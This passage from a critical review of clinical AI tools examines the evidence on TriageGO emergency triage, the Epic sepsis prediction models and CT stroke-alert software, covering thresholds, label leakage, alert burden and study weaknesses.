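The main evidence is *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, a 2025 study in *NEJM AI* by Taylor, Chmura and colleagues. They compared the 180 days before and the 180 days after TriageGO's introduction at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven Health System. Levin and colleagues give the number of visits at the middle and low levels, and the number at levels 1 and 2 can be found by subtraction.

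| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

Nurses also became better at recognizing critical illness. According to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the study at length, they rated as urgent a larger share of the patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care. A department can raise this share by calling more patients urgent, but the number of patients at levels 1 and 2 stayed almost the same while total visits rose by 9%. If the two periods are comparable, the nurses were identifying urgent patients more accurately.

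Patients also reached a first care area sooner after arriving, and their median length of stay in the departments fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other differences between the periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the software.

The largest change was for the sickest patients, who Jikguard reports waited over two hours less before going to critical care. A triage level can get a patient to a doctor sooner, but the transfer also depends on how quickly the doctors decide and whether intensive care has a free bed. A reduction that large suggests something besides triage had changed in the hospitals.

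### The patients who moved down

The number of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose by more than the total number of visits. If nurses had kept assigning levels in the old proportions, about 21,800 of the later visits would have been at level 4 or 5, but 32,300 were. The difference of about 10,500 reflects a net shift of roughly 8,300 visits from level 3 and 2,200 from levels 1 and 2.

Much of the gain in speed probably came from this shift. Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area or sit in a chair instead of waiting for a bed, which leaves more room for others. For someone with a minor problem, this is clearly better than waiting for hours at level 3.

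Some of those patients may not be minor cases. The rise in sensitivity is reassuring because it means nurses assigned fewer critically ill patients to levels 3 to 5. But sensitivity counts a miss at level 4 or 5 the same as a miss at level 3. Before the change, a missed patient was likely to be at level 3, waiting for a bed in the main department. Afterwards, the same patient might be at level 4, in an area where staff expect sprains and sore throats. There could be fewer misses, but more dangerous ones. To rule this out, researchers would have to count the critically ill patients at levels 4 and 5 separately, before and after the change.

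Even a very low rate of missed emergencies would matter. If fast-track staff recognized an emergency late in one in 1,000 of the 10,500 additional low-acuity visits, about ten patients would be affected in half a year. At one in 200, it would be about 50. Jikguard notes that chest pain became more common among low-acuity patients. Most people with chest pain, especially young people, are not having a heart attack, so many of these decisions were surely right, but a hospital would want to know what happened to the other patients.

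That cannot be determined from the study, which did not follow patients after they left the emergency department. If someone went home from the fast track and died two days later, the low-acuity decision could still look correct. Hinson reports that Johns Hopkins also moved patients from level 3 to levels 4 and 5, without increasing risk or length of stay for the low-acuity group. This is encouraging, but it comes from the tool's developers, who are entitled to royalties on the technology, according to a disclosure in ACEP Now.

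### What else changed in those years

The Yale study had no concurrent control group, such as similar departments that did not use the software during the same months, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the results. It helps a little that the three departments did not all start at once. If triage changed abruptly at each department when it started using the software, a single outside event would be unlikely to explain the changes.

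The starting dates also make it hard to separate TriageGO's effect from that of the seasons. Departments introduced TriageGO between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. For a department that started on the first date, the 180 days before ran from late November 2020 to mid-May 2021, and the 180 days after lasted until mid-November. For one that started on the last date, the earlier period ran from October to early April, and the later one lasted until the end of September. In both cases, winter fell before the introduction and summer after it. Emergency departments tend to be fuller and their patients sicker in winter, so one would expect shorter stays and more low-acuity patients in summer even without TriageGO. The first of those winters was also the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic in much of the United States.

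The researchers acknowledged seasonal differences as a limitation and adjusted for the confounders they could measure, which removed about 3 of the 19 minutes. This adjustment may have been enough, but it could not account for factors missing from the records, such as a shortage of inpatient beds or new managers who reorganized the fast track. Comparing each department with the same months a year earlier would have controlled for the season but not the pandemic. Randomizing patients within the same department, as the Dutch MARS-ED trial did with a different risk score, controls for both.

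Many of the people who study TriageGO also have a financial interest in it. In their 2026 paper, Levin and colleagues disclose that Levin and Hinson work for Danaher Diagnostics and, like Johns Hopkins, are entitled to royalties. Danaher paid for that paper. Taylor, who led the Yale study, and another Yale author report research funding from Beckman Coulter, which Danaher also owns. These ties are a good reason to want a replication by people with no stake in the product, though they don't make the visit counts wrong.

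### A financial gain built on extra visits

The 2026 paper puts a dollar value on the Yale results. Revenue at the three departments rose by $15.4 million, from $138.3 million to $153.7 million. Levin and colleagues estimate that costs rose by $2.9 million, because a hospital pays for most of its staff and equipment regardless of how many patients come. They estimate the gain in operating margin at $12.6 million. If every visit instead costs the same, as public-policy analyses often assume, the gain is $0.9 million.

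Revenue per visit hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase came from 7,795 extra visits. Levin and colleagues credit the software with making room for them. In their model, they assume that a department with more demand than capacity can take in more patients in proportion to the time it saves. Under that assumption, cutting the median stay from 311 to 292 minutes makes room for about 6.5% more visits, and the adjusted reduction makes room for about 5%. Visits rose by 9.6%, so at least some of the additional patients must have come for other reasons. One obvious reason is the recovery in emergency visits after the first year of the pandemic. They accept that any remaining confounding in the Yale study would also distort their financial estimates.

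The calculation still shows why a hospital might buy the software regardless of its effect on critically ill patients. With a 5% gain in efficiency, a crowded department could pay up to $66 per visit and break even. A department with no extra patients to take in could pay $8, and only if it cut overtime and agency staff. On these figures, the financial benefit comes from speed, which depends heavily on the thresholds for levels 3 to 5. A hospital that adjusted those thresholds to shorten stays would also be deciding how many sick patients it was willing to send to the fast track.

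### Nurses who agreed and nurses who did not

During the study, the software prompted nurses to say whether they agreed with each recommendation. Nurses who usually agreed generally did better than the software alone, while those who often disagreed always did worse than it.

The high-agreement nurses did better because they disagreed with the software in the right cases. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would only match the software. Taylor and colleagues point out that the high-agreement nurses may have had better clinical judgment to begin with. If so, pressing the other nurses to agree more often would at best bring them up to the software's level, and it would discourage useful disagreements as well as harmful ones.

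Adding nurses' judgment to a model's prediction does not always improve it. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarizes a study of 46,912 visits to six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai system, where nurses and a model both predicted which patients would be admitted. The model identified 70.8% of the admissions and the nurses 64.8%, and combining the two brought no improvement. Hospitals record many admissions, and this model had learned from 1.8 million earlier visits. Nurses probably add more when a patient looks much sicker than the recorded measurements suggest, but an average over all admissions would hardly show that benefit.

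### How the wider evidence compares

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of other digital triage systems and pooled four that predicted critical illness in adults. The average AUROC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients, was 0.874, and the value in a new study would probably fall between 0.80 and 0.92. In each of the four studies, the model's AUROC was higher than that of conventional triage, by 0.065 to 0.120.

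Some of that advantage arises because a triage scale has only five values and leaves many patients tied, while a model can give nearly every patient a different number. Ties usually lower the AUROC, so a nurse who could rank patients within level 3 might close part of the gap. The pooled figure excludes TriageGO because the two TriageGO papers in the review did not report results in a form the reviewers could combine. It also covers models on their own, whereas the Yale study measured nurses who could see a model's advice.

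Ashour and colleagues also estimated that, over 10,000 emergency visits, such models might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness and 45 to 120 more false escalations, in which staff treat a patient as urgent without need. That is about one to ten false escalations for each additional case found, depending on which ends of the two ranges belong together. The hospital in the invented example, which judged a missed case to be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, would accept any ratio in that range.

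These are projections, however, and the reviewers typically assumed that 5 to 10% of patients were critically ill when a study did not report the rate. If the estimates hold at 5% and a department's rate is 2%, the same improvement in sensitivity would prevent only about 5 to 15 misses, with almost as many false escalations as before. At the unfavourable end, that is 26 false escalations for each additional case caught, a ratio the same hospital would reject. TriageGO's results at Yale also differed in that nurses assigned levels 1 and 2 to a smaller share of patients. Any added harm there is therefore more likely to be among patients moved to less urgent levels than in false escalations.

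Calibration is the largest gap in this research. Ashour and colleagues found that studies reported it too inconsistently for the results to be combined. They list this among the main weaknesses of the prediction studies, along with too little testing at hospitals that had not supplied the data. Without calibration results, the pooled AUROC does not show whether such a model would send the right number of patients to level 2. The reviewers conclude that these models need trials at several hospitals and calibration checks in different patient groups before routine use.

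### A trial with an implausible effect on deaths

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) appears to provide the missing evidence on deaths. It reports on 18,000 adults at a public hospital in Istanbul in October 2024. A computer assigned 6,000 patients to each of three systems: the ESI, the Manchester Triage System and Infermedica, a commercial system that compares answers to questions about symptoms with a medical knowledge base. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47) and 39% lower than with the ESI.

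An effect of that size from a triage method would be extraordinary, and the confidence interval makes it hard to believe. The width of such an interval depends mostly on the number of deaths, and one this narrow would require about 370 of the 6,000 Manchester patients and 150 of the 6,000 Infermedica patients to have died during their visit. That is one in 16 of the Manchester group, within 23 days, in a trial that excluded patients with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for lifesaving treatment. Normally, far fewer than one in 100 emergency department patients die there, even counting the most severely ill. Patients waited an average of 15 minutes for a doctor with Infermedica and 35 with the Manchester system, and 20 minutes could not plausibly make such a difference to deaths among stable patients.

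The groups also differed in risk category. Boğa classified 20% of the Manchester patients as "poor" risk, meaning severely abnormal vital signs or life-threatening symptoms, but only 10% of the Infermedica patients. According to the paper, the same clinical definitions applied to everyone. If so, the Manchester group was much sicker from the start, although random assignment should have produced nearly equal shares. If the categories instead came from each triage system's output, the shares are weak evidence of how ill the patients were. Either way, it is unclear why a trial that excluded unstable patients had so many in this category.

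Chance does not easily explain some of the other figures. Satisfaction scores were all between 8 and 10 in the Infermedica group, between 7 and 9 in the ESI group, and between 6 and 8 in the Manchester group. The spread in each group matches an even split of patients across the three possible scores. The table gives scores for all 18,000 patients, although only 12,800 answered the survey. Reviewers checked 300 charts per group for triage errors, yet the paper reports 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000. The ethics committee approved the work in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit. It approved a study of routine data without any intervention, which does not fit a trial that assigned patients to different triage systems.

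Boğa cautions that the results do not establish cause and effect, noting that the trial covered one hospital for a short period and that staff were enthusiastic about a new system. These ordinary limitations do not explain hundreds of deaths among stable patients. The trial should not count as evidence that AI triage saves lives until independent researchers have examined the patient-level data.

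## The Epic sepsis models: one threshold in many hospitals

TriageGO's models learn from the records of each hospital that uses them. Epic Systems, whose electronic health records cover more than half of US patients, instead began its sepsis alerts with one model for every customer and a narrow range of suggested thresholds. Hundreds of hospitals turned it on. Independent researchers then tested the model on their own patients, and their results ranged from useful to no better than chance. The results varied partly because the hospitals and the versions of the model differed, and partly because the researchers counted differently.

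### A new score every 15 minutes

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* (Zhang, Kirchler and Wang, 2026) reports about 49 million cases and 11 million deaths worldwide each year. Antibiotics and fluids can stop sepsis, but its early signs, such as fever, a fast heart rate and confusion, also occur in many milder illnesses. The paper cites a 4 to 7% rise in the risk of death for each hour that antibiotics are late. This rise is relative, so an hour's delay would increase a 10% risk of dying to between 10.4 and 10.7%. A single hour seldom decides a case, but the added risk accumulates over a delay of six or eight hours.

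Before hospitals had predictive models, many used alerts based on the criteria for systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), a short list of abnormal vital signs and blood counts. Two abnormal findings were usually enough to trigger an alert. The 71-year-old woman with a cough, who arrived with a temperature of 38.4 °C and a heart rate of 104, would have triggered one, as would most people with influenza. In the magazine CAP Today, Aquino quotes Isbell, a pathologist at Saint Louis University, who recalls that nearly every patient at the hospital triggered its SIRS alert and that "everybody got pop-up fatigue."

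Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted findings, and Epic fitted it to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and medication orders. Every 15 or 20 minutes the software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, and raises an alert if the score reaches the hospital's threshold. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

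Each patient in the invented department got one estimate, but Epic's model scores a patient who stays for two days nearly 200 times, and any of those scores can set off the alert.

### The Michigan study and Epic's reply

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent test of the model. They examined 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At a threshold of 6, the software flagged 18% of all stays. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, sensitivity was 33% and PPV 12%.

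With that PPV, staff who evaluated each flagged patient once would see eight patients for every case of sepsis. Few hospitals can rely on a single evaluation, because a patient who seems well at the first alert may be ill by the fifth. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that staff who re-evaluate a patient every time the score passes 6, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, would do 109 evaluations per case.

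The study also found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get timely antibiotics. News reports gave this as 7%, which is the share of all patients with sepsis, most of whom doctors had treated promptly. The model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis. About 60% of them got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves roughly 680 who got neither a flag nor timely antibiotics. The model therefore caught about one in five of the patients who did not get timely antibiotics, and it flagged 38 patients for each one it caught.

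Epic objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning needed before real use. In a statement to Jercich for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible. It recommended a higher threshold for doctors and nurses on the wards. It also said that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

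Epic is right that a threshold should depend on who responds to the alert. But the threshold of 6 was the one Michigan's hospital used for its real alerts, and it was within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than two-thirds of cases. The AUROC of 0.63 would have been the same at any threshold, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk.

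Two years later, Epic made the opposite argument in response to a study that compared version 1 with SIRS and two other simple scores at five hospitals. TechTarget reports that Epic's model was more accurate at higher thresholds, but raised its alerts later and missed more cases than SIRS. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that the researchers had set the threshold several points above what most customers use, and that a lower one would give earlier alerts. Both of Epic's replies are correct about thresholds, but together they imply that no threshold makes the model's alerts both early and selective, which is what a low AUROC means in practice.

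### Who counts as having sepsis, and from when

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. No single test establishes sepsis, so researchers have to infer it from records. Epic counted patients whose hospital bills listed sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria close to those of US public health and Medicare authorities, which rely on signs of infection and organ damage. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but addressed a less useful question. Epic's model had learned to predict which patients clinicians would recognize as having sepsis, and when.

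A model built that way can perform well by relying on what doctors have already done. If its inputs include antibiotic orders, the score rises after a doctor orders antibiotics, and the record later shows that the patient had sepsis. The prediction is correct but unneeded, because the doctor had already ordered treatment. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer.

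Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the AUROC depended on which scores were included, using 77,582 stays at Michigan. It was 0.87 with every score up to discharge and 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, however, staff had already ordered a relevant test or treatment by then. With only the scores from before the first such order, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and the PPV at a threshold of 6 was 5%.

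The last figure may somewhat understate the model's accuracy. Patients with sepsis often had only a few hours of scores before the first order, based on sparse records, while patients who never needed such an order had a whole stay to reach a high score. That imbalance would lower the AUROC and could explain why it fell below 0.5. Even so, the drop from 0.87 shows that much of the model's apparent accuracy came from predictions made too late to help anyone.

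### Late alerts in two emergency departments

Michigan's results concern inpatients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluates version 1 at two county emergency departments in Houston, using 145,885 visits in 2023 and a threshold of 6. The software raised an alert in 7,183 visits, about 5%. Sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, a PPV of 7.6%. The reported sensitivity was 14.7%.

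Yet 2,253 of the flagged patients, or 31%, had sepsis at some point during their stay. Of these, 1,703 count as false alarms in the six-hour calculation because their alerts fell outside the window. For 1,126 patients, half of the 2,253, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and for the other 577 it must have come more than six hours before. (The paper's text puts all alerts before onset within six hours of it, but that conflicts with its count of 550 such alerts.) All 1,703 alerts correctly identified patients who had sepsis during their stay, but they were either late or too early to act on.

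The median lead time between the alert and the onset of sepsis was zero. The formula may not have caused all of the delay, because the alert was a pop-up that appeared only when a doctor or nurse opened the patient's chart. A high score could go unseen while the patient waited. The researchers also dated sepsis from the first measured sign of organ damage, which doctors do not always notice at once. An alert half an hour later could still have reached someone who had not yet acted, but the study could not show how often this happened.

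Ostermayer and colleagues conclude that the model did little better than an alert fired at random, but their own figures show a larger advantage. The random alert had a PPV of 0.41% and a sensitivity of 1.3%, and the model's flags were about 18 times as likely to be right. The two alerts performed similarly only on specificity and on the share of unflagged patients without sepsis, and both are high for almost any alert that rarely fires for a rare disease.

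### The same cut-off on different patients

A score of 6 meant different things in different hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of version 1 and found an AUROC of 0.65. The variation between hospitals matters more than this average. In one of those studies, which covered nine hospitals and about 807,000 stays, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest (0.54 and 0.56) at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and highest at two hospitals where 4 to 5% did. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Such patients have abnormal results for many reasons, so sepsis is harder to distinguish.

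The other two studies in the pool come from Michigan and cover overlapping periods, so some patients probably count twice. The overlap hardly affects the pooled result because Michigan's figures are close to the average.

The mix of patients can also change within one hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, applied a threshold of 6 in the weeks around each hospital's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21% in three weeks. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients because they had cancelled routine operations, but the number of alerts still rose by 43%. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The study did not check whether the additional alerts were right, but the volume was a problem for nurses on overstretched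 wards either way.

False alarms are only one cause of alert fatigue. Alerts about patients whom doctors are already treating for sepsis also contribute, because staff learn to expect no new information from them. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, which examined a different alert in a children's intensive care unit, found both problems. The alerts went off more than twice as often as staff wanted, often after staff had already recognized sepsis, and routine breathing treatments triggered about 15% of them. The alerts kept coming unless a nurse completed a form correctly.

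### Version 2 and its local thresholds

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic trained it using a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records, which Epic calls localization. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, while more than 100 organizations still used version 1.

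Those counts come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems, each of which had retrained version 2. With each stay counted once, version 2 had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same patients. Version 2 also depends much less on what doctors have already ordered. When the researchers discarded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03.

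Retraining did not put the hospitals' scores on a common scale. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would need a threshold of 14, Oregon Health & Science University 29, MetroHealth in Cleveland 35 and Emory in Atlanta 37. Michigan would miss many more cases if it used Emory's threshold, and Emory would get far more alerts if it used Michigan's. The score is not a probability either. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that it differed from the observed frequency of sepsis by about five percentage points on average in their own hospitals, where only 2.9% of visits involved sepsis.

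Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2 scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Between 10 and 30% of the patients with sepsis at the four systems met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded them. The 71-year-old woman would have no usable score while the nurse was deciding on her triage level.

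Dutta and colleagues tested how much the definition of sepsis alone affects the model's measured performance. They ran a retrained version 2 in silent mode at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and scored the same 198,494 visits against three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under Medicare's quality measure, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which most researchers use, and 0.85 under the public health surveillance definition. The number of patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. The gap between the highest and lowest AUROC is larger than many of the gaps that vendors advertise between products.

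### Counting patients and counting predictions

In the least favourable study of version 2, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed 31,951 visits and stays at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. The model ran in silent mode without local retraining, and they used Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for each correct flag. Per prediction, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct flag.

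One set of scores can give both results, as an invented example shows. A patient arrives with a fever, improves, and develops sepsis 40 hours after arrival. The software checks her score every hour. Her score is above 25 at hours 1 and 2, stays low until hour 36, and is then above 25 again through hour 39.

A patient-level analysis of the kind used at Tufts takes her highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began. That score is above 25, so she counts as one success, and the analysis ignores the two early alerts. A prediction-level analysis judges each hourly score by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The alerts at hours 1 and 2 count as two false alarms, because sepsis was more than a day away. Hours 32 to 35 count as four misses, because sepsis was near and the score was low. Hours 36 to 39 count as four correct alerts.

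Suppose another patient, who does not have sepsis, goes home after five hours, and her score was above 25 in three of those hours. She counts as one false alarm in the first analysis and three in the second.

Tuttle and colleagues object more fundamentally to patient-level figures because the analysis picks a patient's score by looking back from the onset of sepsis, which a nurse who sees an alert cannot do. The analysis also compares different periods, using the last eight hours before onset for a patient with sepsis and the highest score of the whole visit for everyone else. At Tufts, half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so they had little time to set off a false alarm.

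This second bias can reverse where patients stay longer, and the results from the four health systems fit that pattern. The median number of scores per patient was 93 at Michigan, 83 in Oregon, 16 at Emory and 11 at MetroHealth, and the patient-level AUROC rose in the same order, from 0.82 to 0.92. A patient without sepsis who is scored 93 times has many chances to get a high score. The number of scores cannot be the whole explanation, because Michigan also had the lowest AUROC per prediction. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to sicker patients and to sepsis that begins in hospital, which is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive.

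### Why the other studies found better results

The table compares the Tufts figures with those from the two larger studies. All the figures are for version 2 and use the Sepsis-3 definition or a close variant.

| Study | Retrained locally | AUROC per patient | AUROC per prediction | PPV per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuttle and colleagues | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) | 4% |
| Wong and colleagues | Yes | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 (next 12 hours) | 3–5% |
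| Dutta and colleagues | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | not given |

Local retraining probably accounts for some of the gap between 0.62 and the other prediction-level results, and the Tufts method accounts for some of it too. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each hour after arrival and then averaged the results, so their figure measures only how well the model ranked patients at the same point in their stay. Nearly three-quarters of the sepsis cases began within 12 hours of arrival, when scores were also highest. Pooling all hours therefore raises the AUROC, because it also counts how well the model ranks new arrivals above patients on their third day, a real difference in risk that staff can recognize without software.

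Easy comparisons also raise patient-level figures. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients who went from the emergency department to a ward, where the diagnosis is most in doubt. The same caution applies to an earlier study of version 2, cited by Tuttle and colleagues, which found an AUROC of 0.90 in 35,076 emergency visits.

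The last column of the table shows the alert burden on staff, which is similar across the studies. Despite their much better AUROCs, the four health systems would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours, close to the 25 at Tufts. Sepsis is so rare in any 12-hour period that most alerts are false even when the model ranks patients well. Wong and colleagues found that the number falls to between four and eight when sepsis at any time during the stay is counted. They suggest using this longer horizon to put patients on a watchlist. The 12-hour horizon is the better guide for pop-ups that interrupt a doctor.

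Some hospital models have done better elsewhere. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University, in a community health system and measured AUROCs of 0.906 to 0.960 at four sites. A sepsis model can therefore work in a new health system, at least in how well it ranks patients.

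### How muting can hide the alert that matters

Many hospitals mute the alert for some hours after it fires to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance.

Suppose the 71-year-old woman's score passes the threshold one hour after she arrives. The nurse checks on her, finds her tired but stable, and dismisses the alert, which mutes further alerts for eight hours. Three hours later her blood pressure begins to fall and her score climbs, but the software shows no new alert until the mute ends at hour 9. Sepsis sets in at hour 9½, so the mute has cut the staff's warning from five and a half hours to 30 minutes.

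Such cases are common because patients who are unwell on arrival are more likely both to set off an early false alarm and to develop sepsis later. At Tufts, 13.6% of scores in the first two hours passed the threshold, compared with less than 3% later, so a large share of the mutes would start just before the period when most sepsis begins.

The 0.53 overstates the harm in one respect. Muting withholds the scores of the patients whom the model rates highest, which is bound to ruin its ranking, but staff have already seen an alert for each of those patients within the past eight hours. If the first alert leads to a proper evaluation and a plan to look again, little is lost. The danger is that staff will assume a dismissed alert rules out sepsis for the next eight hours. A hospital could reduce this danger by letting the alert repeat when the score rises well above its level at the time the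 nurse dismissed it, though none of these studies tested that. Wong and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour mute, which greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

### What a few hours' warning is worth

The median lead time was two hours for the 650 patients with sepsis whom the model caught at Tufts. At the four health systems, it ranged from 1.9 hours at Emory to 10.3 hours in Oregon. Long lead times may be misleading, because Wong and colleagues measured from the first time the score passed the threshold. For a quarter of the Oregon patients, this was more than 81 hours before sepsis began, and an alert that early may have been a false alarm about a patient who later happened to develop sepsis.

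About 10% of the patients with sepsis at the four systems died in hospital. If each hour of earlier treatment lowers that risk by a relative 4%, treating patients two hours earlier would prevent roughly one death for every 125 correctly flagged patients. At a PPV of 14.5%, that is roughly one for every 860 patients flagged. The true number of flagged patients per death prevented would be higher, because doctors were already treating some of them and because the 4% comes from observational studies in which patients treated late may have differed in other ways. Many hospitals would still accept 860 extra evaluations to save a life, but far fewer could keep their staff checking flagged patients if there were 24 false alarms for each correct alert.

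There is little evidence about the models' effect on deaths. Epic has cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths from sepsis. The study by Wong and colleagues was not designed to measure outcomes, and neither were the Tufts or Mass General Brigham studies, in which no clinician saw the alerts.

Kandaswamy, Orenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model*, compared about 268,000 visits to two children's emergency departments before the model's introduction with 331,000 afterwards. As with Epic's adult model, performance was worse than the vendor had reported once the researchers accounted for the threshold and the timing of alerts. But the hospitals had the alert interrupt the nurse, and the team then met at once to decide whether the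 child had sepsis. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance, and children got fluids about 17 minutes sooner.

Deaths within 30 days went from 45 of 741 children with sepsis (6.1%) to 52 of 1,114 (4.7%). This drop could be due to chance or to a change in which children were diagnosed. After the alert was introduced, the share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis rose from 0.28% to 0.34%. If the meetings led staff to recognize more mild cases, the death rate would fall even if no child's outcome changed. At the old rate of diagnosis there would have been about 915 cases, and 52 deaths among them would be 5.7%, close to the original 6.1%.

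## Stroke and brain-bleed flags on CT scans

Unlike Epic's sepsis model, software that checks CT scans for strokes and brain bleeds normally analyses each scan once and either flags it or doesn't. The manufacturer has usually fixed the threshold for a flag, so the hospital decides only what happens after a scan is flagged.

### A message to the stroke team or a higher place on the list

One design checks for a large vessel occlusion, a clot that blocks a major artery of the brain. The treatment is thrombectomy, which works better the sooner it starts. A specialist threads a catheter into the artery, usually from the groin, and removes the clot. The scanner sends its images to the manufacturer's servers, and if the software detects a possible blockage, it sends an alert to the whole stroke team's phones.

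The other design looks for bleeding inside the skull, which often gets worse within hours. It moves a suspicious scan ahead of earlier arrivals on the radiologist's reading list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts both designs in one category, computer-aided triage and notification. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), written by FDA staff, reports that the agency has cleared more than 87 such products.

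Averaging the accuracy figures in the FDA's clearance summaries gives a mean sensitivity of 92% and a mean specificity of 91% for twelve products that detect blocked arteries, and 94% and 93% for twelve that detect bleeds. If 12.5% of the scanned patients have a blocked artery, the rate that Mastrianni and colleagues use, 1,000 scans produce about 115 correct alerts, 75 false ones and 10 missed blockages. A hospital that scans more freely and finds a blockage in only 3% of patients would get three false alerts for every correct one.

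The second hospital might want a higher threshold, but it usually cannot set one. It also cannot check calibration, because the software shows no probability. It can only count how often the software is right or wrong, and choose which scans it analyses and who gets alerts on their phones.

### The Houston trial

The best evidence on stroke alerts comes from a trial at four stroke centres in the Houston area from January 2021 to February 2022, described in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The trial used a stepped-wedge design: every hospital started without the alerts, which were then switched on at one hospital after another. The order was random, except that the academic centre went last because it had so many trainees to prepare. Unlike the Yale study of TriageGO, this design allows a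 comparison of hospitals with and without the software in the same months. This is important because treatment times could have fallen even without the software, as stroke centres are always trying to shorten them, partly to keep their accreditation.

The software was Viz LVO, made by Viz.ai. The researchers analysed 243 patients who had a thrombectomy, 140 before the alerts were introduced and 103 after. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell from 100 minutes to 88. Adjusted for age, sex and severity, the reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), and also adjusting for the passage of time hardly changed it. Nearly all of the reduction came after the CT scan, when an alert about the scan could help.

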